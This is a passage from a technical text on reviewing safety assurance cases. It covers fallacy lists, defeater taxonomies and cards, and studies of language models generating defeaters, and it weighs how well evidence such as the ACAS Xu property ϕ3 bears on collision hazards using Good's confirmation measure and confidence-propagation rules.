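Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues recommend counter-cases for finding sources of doubt. Reviewers of a safety argument from Google DeepMind have built full counter-cases. These take a lot of work, so a reviewer with little time can instead negate one important claim and check whether the evidence fits the opposite claim equally well. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues also held two workshops to look for defeaters in their templates, with people from the Ministry of Defence and Dstl and outside experts from the United States and Germany. Outsiders are useful because the people who wrote an argument have already persuaded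 themselves of it.

### Fallacy lists

A list of common mistakes can prompt a reviewer who has run out of ideas. Greenwell and colleagues based theirs on three publicly available safety cases. Two of them read the cases separately, then compared notes and agreed on which passages contained fallacies.

| Safety case | Fallacies | Of which about relevance |
|---|---|---|
| Reducing the vertical distance between aircraft over Europe | 29 | 20 |
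| Storing radioactive waste in a Swiss clay formation | 2 | 0 |
| Managing all European air traffic as one system | 14 | 4 |

In the first case, the developers claimed to have direct evidence that the design of the flight crew training was valid. They gave four premises, but only one was about validity. In the other three, they stated that various parts of the training programme had been specified. A specification can exist and still be wrong, so these three premises gave no evidence about whether the training would work.

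The figure of 20 out of 29 exaggerates how often the developers made this kind of mistake, because 15 of the 20 were the same inference repeated. Counting that inference once leaves 15 fallacies, 6 of which concern relevance. That is still a large share, but the two air traffic cases were preliminary, and three cases are too few to show how common the problem is elsewhere.

The two readers' findings differed a great deal. In the first case, one found 15 fallacies and the other 18, but they had only 4 in common, partly because one reader stopped marking the repeated inference after the first few times. In the third case, however, one reader found all four of the irrelevant distractions and the other found none. A safety case with one reviewer may therefore keep many faults that a second reviewer would have noticed.

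The published list has 33 fallacies in eight groups. "Irrelevant premise" comes closest to describing a true claim that does not bear on the hazard. Oversimplification covers evidence about the wrong system, and "fallacious composition" covers inferences from a system's parts to the whole that ignore how the parts interact. The list also includes appeals to irrelevant authorities. It omits "drawing the wrong conclusion", although one reader had found three examples of it in the first case.

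Greenwell and colleagues first grouped the fallacies by whether they concerned the relevance, acceptability or sufficiency of the premises. They abandoned this grouping because a reviewer would have to know what kind of mistake an argument contained before looking it up. The groups also overlapped. More evidence can repair some arguments whose premises seem irrelevant, which suggests that the premises were actually insufficient.

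### A taxonomy of defeaters

For *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025), Gohar, Hunter and colleagues searched 20 years of publications for safety arguments with recorded defeaters and added some of their own work on small drones. This gave them six safety arguments from ten papers. They sorted the defeaters into seven categories: logical fallacies, context, evidence validity, requirements, system structure, deliberate attacks and uncertainty.

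They put relevance under logical fallacies and attribute the grouping to Greenwell and colleagues, who had dropped it. But a true claim can fail to address the hazard for reasons in other categories. The examples below are all theirs.

| Category | Type | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Logical fallacies | Using the wrong reasons | The drone is safe because it has a high-resolution camera |
| | Drawing the wrong conclusion | The drone receives a signal on the ground, so it will receive one in the air |
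| | Red herring | Choose the newest-looking battery |
| | Appeal to improper authority | NASA has certified the drone, although NASA does not certify drone airframes |
| Evidence validity | Inadequate metrics | The figures behind the maximum wind speed ignore an ageing airframe |
| | Testing and validation | The wind tests did not include turbulence |
| Requirements | Missing requirements | The diagnostics do not check the communications system |

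"Inadequate metrics" is the most useful entry for a reviewer of measured claims, because developers may have carefully measured something that is only loosely connected to the hazard. A reviewer who looked for doubts about relevance only among the logical fallacies would miss this entry.

Many of the remaining examples are ways the drone could fail, such as a battery coming loose in flight. These belong in any hazard analysis, but they are not reasons to think a true claim is irrelevant. A reviewer could go through most of the taxonomy and list dozens of possible failures without questioning an inference.

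Gohar and colleagues suggest using the taxonomy as a checklist, but they have not yet tested it with users. They acknowledge that the categories overlap and that a fixed list may discourage people from thinking of anything new. In the infusion pump review by Jarzębowicz and Wardziński, the reviewer soon stopped using a short checklist and worked faster without it. A list may be more useful at the end of a search, to find anything the reviewer has missed.

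### Defeater Cards

A reviewer who finds a doubt still has to explain it to someone else. Gohar and several of the same colleagues noticed that some published defeaters amount to little more than "Unless it doesn't work". In *Defeater Cards*, they propose a form for recording each doubt. They reviewed 46 papers, drew up 16 criteria for good documentation, and arranged the form around the questions what, why, who, when, where and how.

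The "why" section is the most useful for finding doubts about relevance. It has fields for the rationale, the underlying assumptions and the potential impact. Someone who filled it in for ϕ3 would have to write that the proof assumes a turn at 1,800 feet is early enough to prevent a collision. The next reader could then check that assumption against the closing speed.

One case study concerns a drone that flies beyond its operator's sight. Its safety case claims that the drone reliably detects other aircraft by combining radar, a camera and position signals from those aircraft. The developers assumed that combining sensors would make detection more reliable. The card records that badly calibrated sensors can share errors, which combining them makes worse. The system's confidence figure then no longer reliably indicates how well it is detecting aircraft. This is a doubt about relevance because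 the figure may be calculated correctly and still not show whether the drone will detect an aircraft.

According to the card, the problem appeared in 15% of 100 test missions. The proposed remedy keeps the camera from pointing too close to the sun. But the card also lists partial cloud and radar clutter as causes, which the remedy doesn't address. Such a mismatch is fairly easy to spot because the form puts the causes and the remedy on the same page.

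The other case study is a DNA circuit of a kind that might one day help deliver drugs inside the body. The claim in its safety case is that the circuit reliably records the order in which its inputs arrive. According to the card, changes in reaction speed or concentration can shift the timing of the output. The developers had relied on unwritten assumptions about reaction speed, which they had to write down to fill in the card.

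In both studies, the people who designed the form also filled it in. They have published 12 more cards covering seven systems, but no trial with independent users. They also warn of "defeater hacking", in which developers record many minor doubts and leave out the serious ones. Having many well-written cards could make these omissions harder to notice.

### Language models as a source of doubts

Since 2023, researchers have tried using large language models to suggest defeaters. The early studies used versions of GPT-4, which is several generations old, so their results are a poor guide to what current models can do. The studies still show what researchers have measured and left out.

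Shahandashti, Belle and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases*, first asked GPT-4 Turbo 22 questions about eliminative argumentation, such as what kinds of defeater exist. Two researchers marked the answers from 1 (correct) to 5 (incorrect), and the average was 1.40. This shows that the model could answer questions about the notation, but not that it could find a fault in an argument.

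The follow-up in 2024 was a harder test. In *Using GPT-4 Turbo To Automatically Identify Defeaters In Assurance Cases*, Shahandashti, Belle and colleagues removed the defeaters from nine fragments of published safety cases and asked the model to supply its own. Eight fragments came from the case for the machine protection system at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, and one came from air traffic control. Two assessors rated the model's defeaters from 1 (totally reasonable) to 5 (unreasonable).

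| | No background information | With background information |
|---|---|---|
| No example defeater | 4.72 | 4.00 |
| One example defeater | 2.94 | 3.89 |

The best result was therefore only "moderately reasonable". The prompt explained all three kinds of defeater, but the study did not report results for each kind. The reference set could not have supported much of a comparison anyway, because 16 of the 20 original defeaters were rebutting, 2 were undermining and 2 were undercutting. The two labelled undercutting were that communications between subsystems fail and that undiagnosed events shut down the beam unnecessarily. Both describe things that could go wrong in the machine, not reasons why true premises might fail to support a conclusion.

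CoDefeater, a 2024 tool from the group that developed the drone taxonomy, uses language models to look for defeaters. In one test around that time, researchers asked a model for defeaters to 58 statements in an argument about CERN's Large Hadron Collider. Human assessors judged that the model's answers fully matched more than half of the existing defeaters.

### The 171 generated defeaters

The most informative study looked at whether engineers would use a model's output. *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation* (Viger, 2025) summarised this work, which Viger did with colleagues at the University of Toronto, Critical Systems Labs and elsewhere. They used GPT-4 to generate 171 defeaters for two industrial cases, for a car's adaptive cruise control and the CERN system. Each defeater had to state the problem, where in the argument it applied and why it mattered.

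Three reviewers assessed the full set, and eight practitioners tried the method while working on safety cases:

- about 52% of the generated defeaters gave concrete information in all three parts;
- about 5% were so irrelevant or incoherent that nobody could repair them;
- the practitioners added about 32% of the defeaters generated for them to their cases;
- in the user study, about 30% of the defeaters came only from the model and about 23% only from the people.

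The 32% is the best available measure of usefulness, because somebody had to decide that each of those doubts belonged in the case. The 52% measures how specific the wording was, and a defeater can describe a precise fault in a precise claim and still be trivial. The practitioners found the model especially useful as a check after their own first attempt. Working in that order would also keep the model's suggestions from limiting the ideas they came up with on their own.

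Viger argues that a model's mistakes do little harm here, because an invented doubt leads to extra caution rather than false confidence. This is true of a single doubt, but a team that has answered 100 suggestions may believe it has searched thoroughly, even if none of them questioned whether the main proof was relevant. Because a long list also takes time to work through, *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) proposes a way to rank defeaters for investigation.

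In *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2025) used Cohen's kappa to measure how well two human reviewers had agreed on the same defeaters. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The reviewers had marked each part of a defeater 0 (missing or unusable), 1 (generic) or 2 (specific and reasonable).

| Part of the defeater | Cruise control | CERN |
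|---|---|---|
| What the problem is | 0.38 | 0.17 |
| Where it applies | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| Why it matters | −0.02 | 0.15 |

The reviewers agreed least on why a defeater mattered, which is the part closest to relevance. For the cruise control case, they gave the same mark to 42 of 75 explanations, about as many as chance would produce. Both gave most explanations the top mark, which makes chance agreement high and kappa low. Even so, the marks are a weak basis for judging which defeaters were good.

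Rohlinger and colleagues then trained a small classifier to give the marks automatically. They trained it mainly on defeaters that the reviewers had marked alike and tested it on those where they had differed. Its average F1 score, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1, was 0.84, but this overstates how well it did. When they compared it with one reviewer at a time, it scored between 0.43 and 0.69. It also gave the top mark to 169 of the 184 parts that it assessed for what the problem was and why it mattered. The reviewers had given all of these parts a 1 or a 2, so a top mark was bound to match one reviewer whenever the two disagreed.

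The study includes a measure called relevance, but it measures how similar a defeater's wording is to that of the safety case. A doubt about whether a claim bears on the hazard may well score badly, because it often introduces something the argument left out. For example, "The aircraft will meet in less than a second" shares few words with an argument about network scores.

None of these studies separately scored doubts about relevance (whether a true claim bears on the hazard). Their results therefore don't show whether a model would have noticed the problem with ϕ3.

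### NASA's critique

In *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, NASA researchers Graydon and Lehman (2025) found 14 works on language models and assurance arguments, six of them about generating defeaters. They concluded that none of the studies had shown the models to be effective.

They object mainly to tests that compare a model's output with a published example. The examples were often older than the model, so it may have been repeating its training data. They were also small academic fragments with little of the detail that real certification requires. A match with the original list shows only that the model found the same doubts as the people who wrote the list, who may have missed the important ones.

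Graydon and Lehman also note that many published "defeaters" are failure conditions, such as a loss of power, that ordinary safety analysis should already have found. They ask what a separate search for defeaters adds to that analysis and how much effort it takes. The search may well find doubts about relevance that the analysis misses, because a list of component failures will not show that a proof concerns the wrong property. The studies would have to count those doubts to demonstrate this benefit.

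Graydon and Lehman also worry about how engineers will use the models. Checking a model's suggestions is a different task from thinking of doubts, and nobody knows how well engineers do it. Thinking is the hard part of the work, and an engineer under pressure may be tempted to skip it when the model has already produced a plausible list. Graydon and Lehman recommend comparing models with unaided engineers and with other aids, such as a printed checklist of common defeaters.

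Bloomfield (2025), in *People struggle to produce good assurance cases… would AI do any better?*, expects the burden of proof to shift, so that engineers who now have to justify using AI in assurance cases may in future have to justify not using it. This is more plausible because models have improved a great deal since the studies that Graydon and Lehman reviewed. A proper experiment is still needed, because the result also depends on the engineers who check the models' output.

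A suitable experiment would start with finished safety cases and replace some relevant evidence with true claims that have no bearing on the hazard. One group of reviewers would work alone, one with a checklist and one with a current model. The researchers would count how many planted claims each group found and how many sound steps it wrongly rejected. The prompt matters too. A reviewer could ask the model to describe an accident in which every verified claim in the argument is true, rather than asking for defeaters in general. The reviewer could then check the answer claim by claim, which is easier than judging whether a doubt is reasonable.

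## Weighing whether the evidence bears on the claim that matters

Evidence can still be useful when its relevance is in doubt. For example, the proof of ϕ3 gives some reason to trust the networks' training, and a reviewer has to judge how strong that reason is. Assurance 2.0 uses confirmation measures for this, which are numbers or grades for how much better the evidence fits a claim than its denial. Baconian counting instead gives every removed doubt the same weight.

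### Good's measure

P(C|E), the probability that a claim C is true given the evidence E, is the obvious way to express confidence in C, but Bloomfield and Rushby point out that it may be high only because C already seemed likely. If a reviewer was already 99% sure of C, worthless evidence leaves the reviewer 99% sure.

To find out whether the evidence did any work, they recommend a measure that I. J. Good and Alan Turing developed while breaking codes in the Second World War:

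Good(C, E) = log [ P(E|C) / P(E|¬C) ]

P(E|C) is the probability of obtaining the evidence if the claim is true, and P(E|¬C) is the probability of obtaining it if the claim is false. If the two are equal, the ratio P(E|C)/P(E|¬C) is 1, its logarithm is 0, and the evidence is irrelevant to the claim. The evidence supports the claim if the logarithm is positive and counts against it if the logarithm is negative.

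The ratio also shows how far the evidence should change a reviewer's mind. The odds of C are P(C) divided by 1 − P(C), and Bayes' theorem gives:

odds of C after E = odds of C before E × P(E|C) / P(E|¬C)

*Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) shows how P(C|E), the probability of the claim given the evidence, can mislead. In its model of software testing, a program that passes its tests has a 99.5% chance of being correct. But a correct program is only about three times as likely to pass as an incorrect one (98.5% against 33%). Most of the confidence comes from the model's assumptions, which make the program 98.5% likely to be correct before testing.

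The main weakness in the model was the test oracle, which decides whether each test result is right. Bloomfield and Rushby added a requirement that the specification be easy to test, which makes a good oracle more likely. Incorrect programs then passed only 13% of the time. This is a large improvement in the evidence, but P(C|E) rose only from 99.49% to 99.85%.

Another measure, from the economist John Maynard Keynes, compares P(C|E) with P(C), the reviewer's confidence before seeing the evidence. It can also be calculated from P(E|C) and P(E), so Bloomfield and Rushby suggest estimating it both ways to check whether an expert's answers agree. Good's measure is better suited to doubts about relevance because it uses P(E|¬C), which reviewers can't estimate without imagining that the claim is false.

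### Weighing the proof of ϕ3

Suppose a reviewer in 2017, before anyone had found the collisions, gives the claim "no collision in the defined encounters" even odds. The probabilities below are illustrative.

| Evidence | Claim | Chance of the evidence if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | Ratio | Even odds become |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The solver proves ϕ3 | No collision in the defined encounters | 0.95 | 0.85 | 1.12 | 53% |
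| An analysis of the whole control loop finds no path to a collision | No collision in the defined encounters | 0.90 | 0.05 | 18 | 95% |
| The solver proves ϕ3 | ϕ3 holds on the 42 networks | 0.95 | 0.001 | 950 | 99.9% |

In the first row, a safe system would probably satisfy ϕ3, although it could violate ϕ3 harmlessly because a turn within those bounds comes too late to matter. An unsafe system would probably satisfy it too. In the prototype, ϕ3 held on all 42 networks, but Bak and Tran still found collisions.

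The closed-loop analysis separates safe systems from unsafe ones much better than ϕ3 does. A safe system might still fail it if rounding the inputs created a path to a collision that the original networks would avoid, and an unsafe system might pass if the aircraft came too close only between the one-second checks. But an unsafe system is far less likely to pass this analysis than to satisfy ϕ3.

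The third row shows how strongly the proof supports its own measured claim, ϕ3. If ϕ3 were false on one of the networks, the solver could report a proof only by missing a counterexample, which should be rare. The proof is therefore nearly decisive about ϕ3, even though it is nearly useless as evidence about collisions. If a developer reports only that the evidence is "very strong," readers can't tell which of these two claims the developer means.

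This difference can be hard to see when the reviewer starts out confident. A reviewer who was already 99% sure that the aircraft would not collide would be 99.1% sure after the proof. A safety case that reported "99.1% confidence, supported by formal proof" would be accurate, but readers would probably attribute most of that confidence to the proof.

A counterexample to ϕ3 would have been more informative than the proof. On the figures above, a safe system fails to yield a proof 5% of the time and an unsafe one 15% of the time, so a failure would lower a 50% probability that the system is safe to 25%. ϕ3 is therefore a sensible check during development, when engineers can investigate a failure. It is much weaker as evidence in a finished safety case, where readers usually see only the properties that held.

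Reviewers should also weigh the evidence against the claim they care about, not just against another claim that implies it. Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate this with a card that someone draws and reports to be an ace. The ace of hearts would always produce this report, while only 3 of the other 51 cards would, so the likelihood ratio for "it is the ace of hearts" is 17. Red and black cards are equally likely to be aces, so the ratio for "it is red" is 1. The report strongly supports the first claim but has no bearing on the second, even though the first implies the second.

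### Claims chosen because they will pass

The formula also shows why proving a claim chosen for being easy to prove may add little evidence of safety. P(E|C) can't exceed 1, so the ratio can't exceed 1/P(E|¬C). If 85% of unsafe systems would satisfy the property, the ratio is at most 1.18, which raises a 50% probability of safety to at most 54%. A better solver or a second proof can't raise that limit. To raise the probability from 50% to 95%, a result must occur in no more than about 5% of unsafe systems.

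If developers pick a claim that will pass whether or not the system is safe, P(E|¬C) is high and passing is very weak evidence of safety. Confirmation bias can lead them to this choice even if they don't mean to mislead anyone.

A similar problem arises if developers choose which properties to report after seeing the results. Suppose a property holds on 90% of safe systems and 50% of unsafe ones, which gives a likelihood ratio of 1.8. A developer checks ten such properties and reports one that held. If the results are independent, an unsafe system would satisfy at least one of the ten 99.9% of the time, so the report is almost no evidence of safety. If all ten held, the ratio would be about 357. A reviewer therefore needs to know how many properties the developers tried. Katz and colleagues reported the properties that failed as well as those that held, so readers can account for this selection.

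Bloomfield and Rushby recommend looking for evidence that would be surprising if the claim were untrue. For a collision avoidance system, that favours a determined search for collisions over a check that everyone expects the system to pass. Before running an analysis, developers could also write down what result they would expect from an unsafe system. If they would expect the same result from a safe one, they can skip the analysis.

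### The sum of doubts

A confirmation measure weighs one piece of evidence against one claim. To see how a doubt about relevance affects the next claim up, a reviewer can use a rule called the sum of doubts. Doubt in a claim is 1 minus confidence in it, and for a step with one subclaim and one side claim:

doubt in the parent claim ≤ doubt in the subclaim + doubt in the side claim

The rule applies to deductive steps, where the parent claim can be false only if the subclaim or the side claim is false. The chance that at least one of them is false can't exceed the sum of their individual chances of being false.

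Suppose a reviewer assigns a doubt of 0.001 to the proof and 0.4 to the side claim that the property excludes the hazard. Doubt in the parent claim could then be as high as 0.401. A perfect proof would lower this bound only to 0.4, while halving the doubt about the side claim would lower it to 0.201.

The rule limits how much confidence this argument can justify. The parent claim may still be true, and separate evidence could support it. For ϕ3, a doubt of 0.4 is also far too low. A reviewer who accepted the earlier likelihoods would be only 53% sure that the aircraft stay apart after seeing the proof, so the same reviewer could not consistently be 60% sure that ϕ3 is enough to keep them apart. Because the side claim is false, the argument gives the parent claim no support.

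Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend the sum of doubts for general use. It works badly in large arguments because small doubts add up until the top claim has almost no support. A hundred premises, each with 99% confidence, give a total doubt of 1 and therefore no guaranteed confidence. The rule also largely ignores the shape of the argument, and deleting a branch of evidence makes the result look better.

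Bloomfield and Rushby discuss an example from *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, about taking a dangerous AI function out of service within a week of a new kind of cyberattack. It has three subclaims: monitoring detects the attack (48% confidence), staff then update the safety case (81%), and they then take the system offline (56%). The doubts add up to more than 100%, so summing them gives zero confidence that all three happen. Multiplying the confidence figures gives about 22%, which Bloomfield and Rushby consider exactly right in this case because each figure already assumes that the earlier steps succeeded.

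Their newer method uses a different calculation depending on why the subclaims support the parent. Suppose testing gives 95% confidence that a program has no unreachable code, and an independent analysis gives 90%. Each can catch what the other misses, so the method multiplies the doubts, 0.05 × 0.10, to get 0.005, which leaves 99.5% confidence. It then multiplies this by the confidence in the side claim that the two are independent enough. If that confidence is 90%, the result falls to just under 90%.

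The lesson about relevance still holds when the method changes. For a step with one subclaim, confidence in the parent claim is normally confidence in the subclaim multiplied by confidence in the side claim. For the proof, this gives 0.999 × 0.6, or about 0.6, so a better proof still makes no useful difference.

### Problems with the estimates

All of these calculations depend on someone's judgement of how likely the evidence would be, and psychologists have shown that people make basic mistakes about probability. In one experiment, people read about Linda, a former philosophy student who cared about social justice. Most judged it more probable that she was a bank teller active in the feminist movement than that she was a bank teller, which can't be right because the first description includes the second. Bloomfield and Rushby favour the explanation that people were judging which description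 the evidence supported better. If so, people judge confirmation more naturally than probability, and an expert asked for P(C|E) may instead judge how strongly the evidence supports the claim, without noticing.

Judgements about arguments also vary. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016) describes an experiment by Cyra and Górski in which 31 master's students rated steps in arguments on a five-point scale. When the same student rated the same conclusion twice, the two ratings typically differed by 0.62 to 1.03 points, depending on the type of step.

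Bloomfield and Rushby suggest a verbal scale with representative probabilities: certain (1.0), very confident (0.99), confident (0.9), neutral (0.5), surprised (0.1) and very surprised (0.01). Suppose an expert is confident of seeing the evidence if the claim is true. If the expert would be surprised to see it when the claim is false, the ratio of the two probabilities is 9. If the expert would be neutral, one step up the scale, the ratio is 1.8, so a difference of one step can matter a great deal.

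The conclusion about ϕ3 is less sensitive. Even if only 70% of unsafe systems would satisfy it, and every safe one would, a 50% probability that the system is safe could rise only to 59%. A reviewer can often be sure that evidence is weak without knowing exactly how weak. Showing that evidence is strong takes more care, because the result depends on a small probability that is hard to estimate.

Overlapping evidence causes another problem. If a reviewer multiplied the ratios of ten properties like ϕ3, each 1.12, the claim's probability would appear to rise from 50% to about 75%. But a network that satisfies one of these properties is likely to satisfy the others, whether or not the aircraft can collide. Multiplying is valid only if the results are independent both when the claim is true and when it is false. When they are not, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest Bayesian networks, which model how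 the judgements depend on one another. They also recommend a different kind of evidence over more of the same, because another success is expected after many successful tests, while a different kind of analysis might still reveal something new.

The alternative to C can also be too vague to reason about. "The aircraft can collide" covers many different faults, and P(E|¬C) is an average over all of them. Suppose that one unsafe system in nine ignores intruders directly ahead and satisfies ϕ3 only 5% of the time, while the others have faults elsewhere and satisfy it 95% of the time. The average is 0.85, as in the example above. If half of the unsafe systems ignored intruders directly ahead, the average would be 0.5, and the proof would raise the probability of C from 50% to 66%.

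Good showed that the choice of alternative can reverse the effect of evidence. His example has two possible worlds, each with a million other birds. One has 100 ravens, all black, and the other has 1,000 black ravens and one white one. A bird picked at random is about ten times as likely to be a black raven in the second world, so picking one counts against the claim that all ravens are black.

A reviewer can reduce the vagueness by replacing ¬C with a specific accident, such as the one in which the networks turned a slow aircraft back into the intruder's path. A system with that fault is about as likely to satisfy ϕ3 as a safe one, so the proof gives no reason to rule out this accident. The reviewer can conclude this without estimating how common each fault is.

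### Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples

Graydon and Holloway examined 12 techniques for calculating confidence in an assurance argument, all older than Assurance 2.0. When they changed the inputs to the inventors' own examples, nine techniques gave implausible answers. The other three had no worked example suitable for adapting, but Bloomfield and Rushby, among others, later wrote that all 12 had failed.

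Several of the failures concern relevance:

- One technique rated a system as safe with 90% confidence when the reviewer was 99.9% sure that the list of hazards was complete. When the reviewer was only 0.1% sure, the result was still 86%.
- Another might accept a claim even if the evidence came from an entirely different system, because it averages the suitability of the context with other factors.
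- A third asked whether people had worked independently on a hazard log, attended workshops and had records of their competence. Two hopelessly incompetent engineers could earn top marks, because records showing their incompetence would still count as records.

The last technique asks questions that a bad hazard log could pass as easily as a good one. In Good's terms, P(E|¬C) is high.

Graydon and Holloway also found that irrelevant choices could change the technique's result. In one argument about 21 hazards, the evidence on one hazard was strongly unfavourable, but the technique accepted the system because good evidence on the others outweighed it. When they combined 19 of the well-controlled hazards into one, the technique rejected the system, although neither the system nor what anyone knew about it had changed. A developer could therefore hide a serious problem by splitting well-controlled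 hazards into smaller ones.

They concluded that nobody should use these techniques to approve critical systems without stronger evidence that they work. Researchers would need to show that different people get similar results, that equally good arguments for the same system get similar scores, and that systems with low scores have more accidents. The techniques also lack trustworthy input figures. Precise results could make matters worse by leading readers to trust guesses.

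Bloomfield and Rushby reply that the older techniques combined two tasks, deciding whether an argument is sound and measuring how strong it is. Assurance 2.0 requires reviewers to settle soundness first, so they would never calculate confidence in an argument whose hazard list had a 0.1% chance of being complete. If they did, multiplying by the side claim's 0.1% probability would reduce 90% confidence to 0.09%, a sensible result.

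This deals with the hazard list example. It is less convincing for arguments that cover many hazards, because the new method still takes a weighted average of the confidence in each claim. With 20 equally important hazards, 19 at 95% confidence and one at 5%, the average is 90.5%. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that the average is not very sensitive to one bad value, and rely on reviewers to have already rejected the weak claim.

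The numbers therefore give little protection against a mistake the reviewers missed. If a reviewer read only the English description of ϕ3 and rated the side claim at 95%, the calculation would yield about 95% confidence in a false step. Bloomfield and Rushby support their method with worked examples, not with the kinds of trial Graydon and Holloway asked for.

### Using the ideas without the numbers

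Bloomfield and Rushby do not ask reviewers to rely on exact values. They say the probabilities in their testing example were "plucked from the air", and that the relationships between the values matter more than the values themselves. They prefer an estimate for confirmation measures, but require only that the written justification consider how far the evidence supports the claim over its alternatives. They advise against making a particular score a rigid condition for accepting evidence. Reviewers have also used graded judgements for Google DeepMind's evaluations.

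A reviewer who doubts that a result is relevant can ask, "How surprised would you be to see this result if the system were unsafe?" For the proof of ϕ3, an honest expert would answer "not at all". That answer is enough to show that the proof should count for little as evidence, and a developer who disagrees has to name the kind of unsafe system for which the proof would have failed. The numbers are more useful for testing how much a conclusion depends on a judgement, or for comparing two ways to spend the same money.

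Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues (2025), in *Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic*, would rather drop the numbers because, they argue, a probability does not show how much knowledge lies behind it. They label each claim true, false or uncertain, and call it true or false only if the knowledge behind it is strong or they can safely treat the claim as an assumption. If the side claim of a step is false or uncertain, the parent claim is uncertain, however good the evidence below it. They mention a numerical version of this rule, which treats complete ignorance as 50%, but warn against using it. With the figures from the proof, the numerical version would give 80% confidence where Bloomfield and Rushby's method gives 60%.

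One example is a machine-learning tool that looks for cracks in photographs of a structure. The developers want to claim that it performs as well as an expert inspecting the structure in person, but their good evidence is that it matches experts who look at the same photographs. Experts might find more cracks in person. The side claim that matching experts on photographs means matching them in person is therefore uncertain, and so is the top claim about the tool's performance. Testing the tool on more photographs of the same kind would not resolve this doubt, but comparing it with in-person inspections could.

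This rule prevents a strong measurement from hiding a weak link, but it cannot show which of several uncertain claims matters most. Hafver and colleagues have not yet tested it on real cases. Other researchers are still trying to improve numerical measures of confidence. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) replaces a single probability with separate values for belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which lets a reviewer distinguish a claim that nobody has investigated from one with evidence on both sides.

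## Settling defeaters and deciding when to stop

A reviewer who realizes that the proof of ϕ3 is almost no evidence about collisions has found a defeater, but someone still has to settle it. In Assurance 2.0, people do this by building a small argument, called a subcase, beneath the defeater. They sustain the defeater if the subcase shows that it is true and refute it if the subcase shows that it is false.

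### What to do about a defeater

The defeater "a turn ordered within the bounds of ϕ3 comes too late to prevent a collision" challenges the side claim that such turns are enough to keep the aircraft apart.

The developers will probably try to refute the defeater. Bloomfield and colleagues let them add a second-level defeater, a doubt about the original doubt. For example, they might object that the reviewer's calculation used the lowest speeds that ϕ3 covers. This objection fails because faster aircraft would have even less time to turn, so the original defeater remains. A doubt about the three untested networks would be easier to refute, because a turn may well be unnecessary in the cases they cover.

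If the defeater is true, the developers normally have to change the argument, the system or both. For ACAS Xu, they could replace ϕ3 with Bak and Tran's analysis and fly the rounded version of the networks. Bloomfield and colleagues also mention adding a runtime monitor, which watches the system in use and intervenes when it detects a dangerous condition. A monitor for ACAS Xu could predict the paths of both aircraft and override a bad advisory. The developers would then have to show that the monitor acts early enough, which they could not show for ϕ3.

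After the change, the developers can mark the defeater as addressed, which turns it and its subcase into a comment. Later readers may find the comment puzzling, because the argument it attacked is no longer there. The developers can add an explanation, or rewrite the subcase to show why the defeater fails against the new argument. Rewriting takes longer, but it gives the next reviewer reasoning to check.

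The developers can also narrow the top claim until the defeater no longer applies, or accept the defeater as a residual doubt and give their reasons. Both options are legitimate, but either can leave the hazard unchanged.

### Narrowing the claim

Steve Barrett and colleagues describe the attraction of a narrower claim in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*. A developer can make a strong claim, such as that an AI system poses no cyber risk at all, and have little confidence in it. Or the developer can claim only that the probability of harm above a stated cost is below a stated limit, and perhaps have more confidence in that. For ACAS Xu, the developers could choose among claims like these:

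| Top claim | Does the evidence support it? | What it leaves uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft using the networks never have a near mid-air collision | No, because Bak and Tran found collisions | Nothing |
| Aircraft using the rounded system never have one when the ownship flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second | Yes, in ideal conditions and with one check a second | Slower flight, sensor errors and delays |
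| ϕ3 holds on 42 networks | Yes | The whole collision hazard |

A case for the last claim could be sound, with no defeater left to answer, and still be worthless as a case about collisions. The relevance defeater disappears from the diagram only because the claim no longer mentions the hazard. It applies again as soon as somebody cites the case as a reason to let the aircraft fly.

The claim about fast aircraft is more useful, but only if the operator keeps the aircraft within those speeds. No aircraft can do that for a whole flight, since it has to take off and land, so something else must prevent collisions while it flies slowly. Whenever developers narrow a claim, the reviewer should return to the hazard list and keep the hazard open unless something else covers the part they dropped.

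### Accepting a residual doubt

Bloomfield and Rushby allow developers to leave a doubt in place if its risk is low enough. The developers have to consider how likely they are to be wrong in setting the doubt aside, and the worst that could happen if they are. Bloomfield and Rushby sort the results into four levels:

- **Significant:** the doubt is above the threshold for concern by itself, so the developers must remove it or reduce the risk.
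- **Minor:** one such doubt is acceptable, but many together might not be. An example is a question that a code-checking tool could not decide and a person had to judge. Ten of these might be fine, but not 100.
- **Manageable:** a group of minor doubts is small enough that their combined risk stays below the threshold.
- **Negligible:** even many doubts of this kind do not matter, such as a tool's warnings about programming style.

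Only manageable and negligible doubts may remain at the final assessment.

The developers could plausibly accept the risk that rounding errors misled the solver, at least in a safety case that claims only that ϕ3 holds. Katz and colleagues took reasonable precautions, and the developers could argue that an undetected error is unlikely. They could not do the same with the doubt about late turns in a safety case about collisions, because that doubt is certainly true and removes the only support for the claim that the aircraft stay apart.

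The low collision rate in random simulations is not enough to justify accepting the collisions, because real traffic is not a random sample of speeds and angles, so the simulated rate does not give the risk in service. A regulator might still tolerate a rare collision if the system prevented many more. In that case, the developers should change the top claim to "fewer collisions than without the system" rather than hide the change in a list of residual doubts.

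Barrett and colleagues found that Assurance 2.0 requires this risk assessment but gives no method for it. They had difficulty with an argument about new kinds of AI-enabled cyberattack. Developers can't test for attacks that nobody has thought of, so they rely on monitoring after release. The monitoring might miss an attack, and to accept that residual doubt, the developers must estimate the harm from these unknown attacks. Barrett and colleagues suggest arguing instead that society or the system could withstand the harm and recover, but they do not develop the idea.

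### How an open doubt spreads through the argument

Assurance 2.0 gives every claim one of three statuses: true, false or unsupported. The rules start at the bottom of the tree and work up:

- An assumption counts as true. Any other claim with nothing beneath it is unsupported.
- A measured claim is true if its evidence is present, whatever the quality of that evidence.
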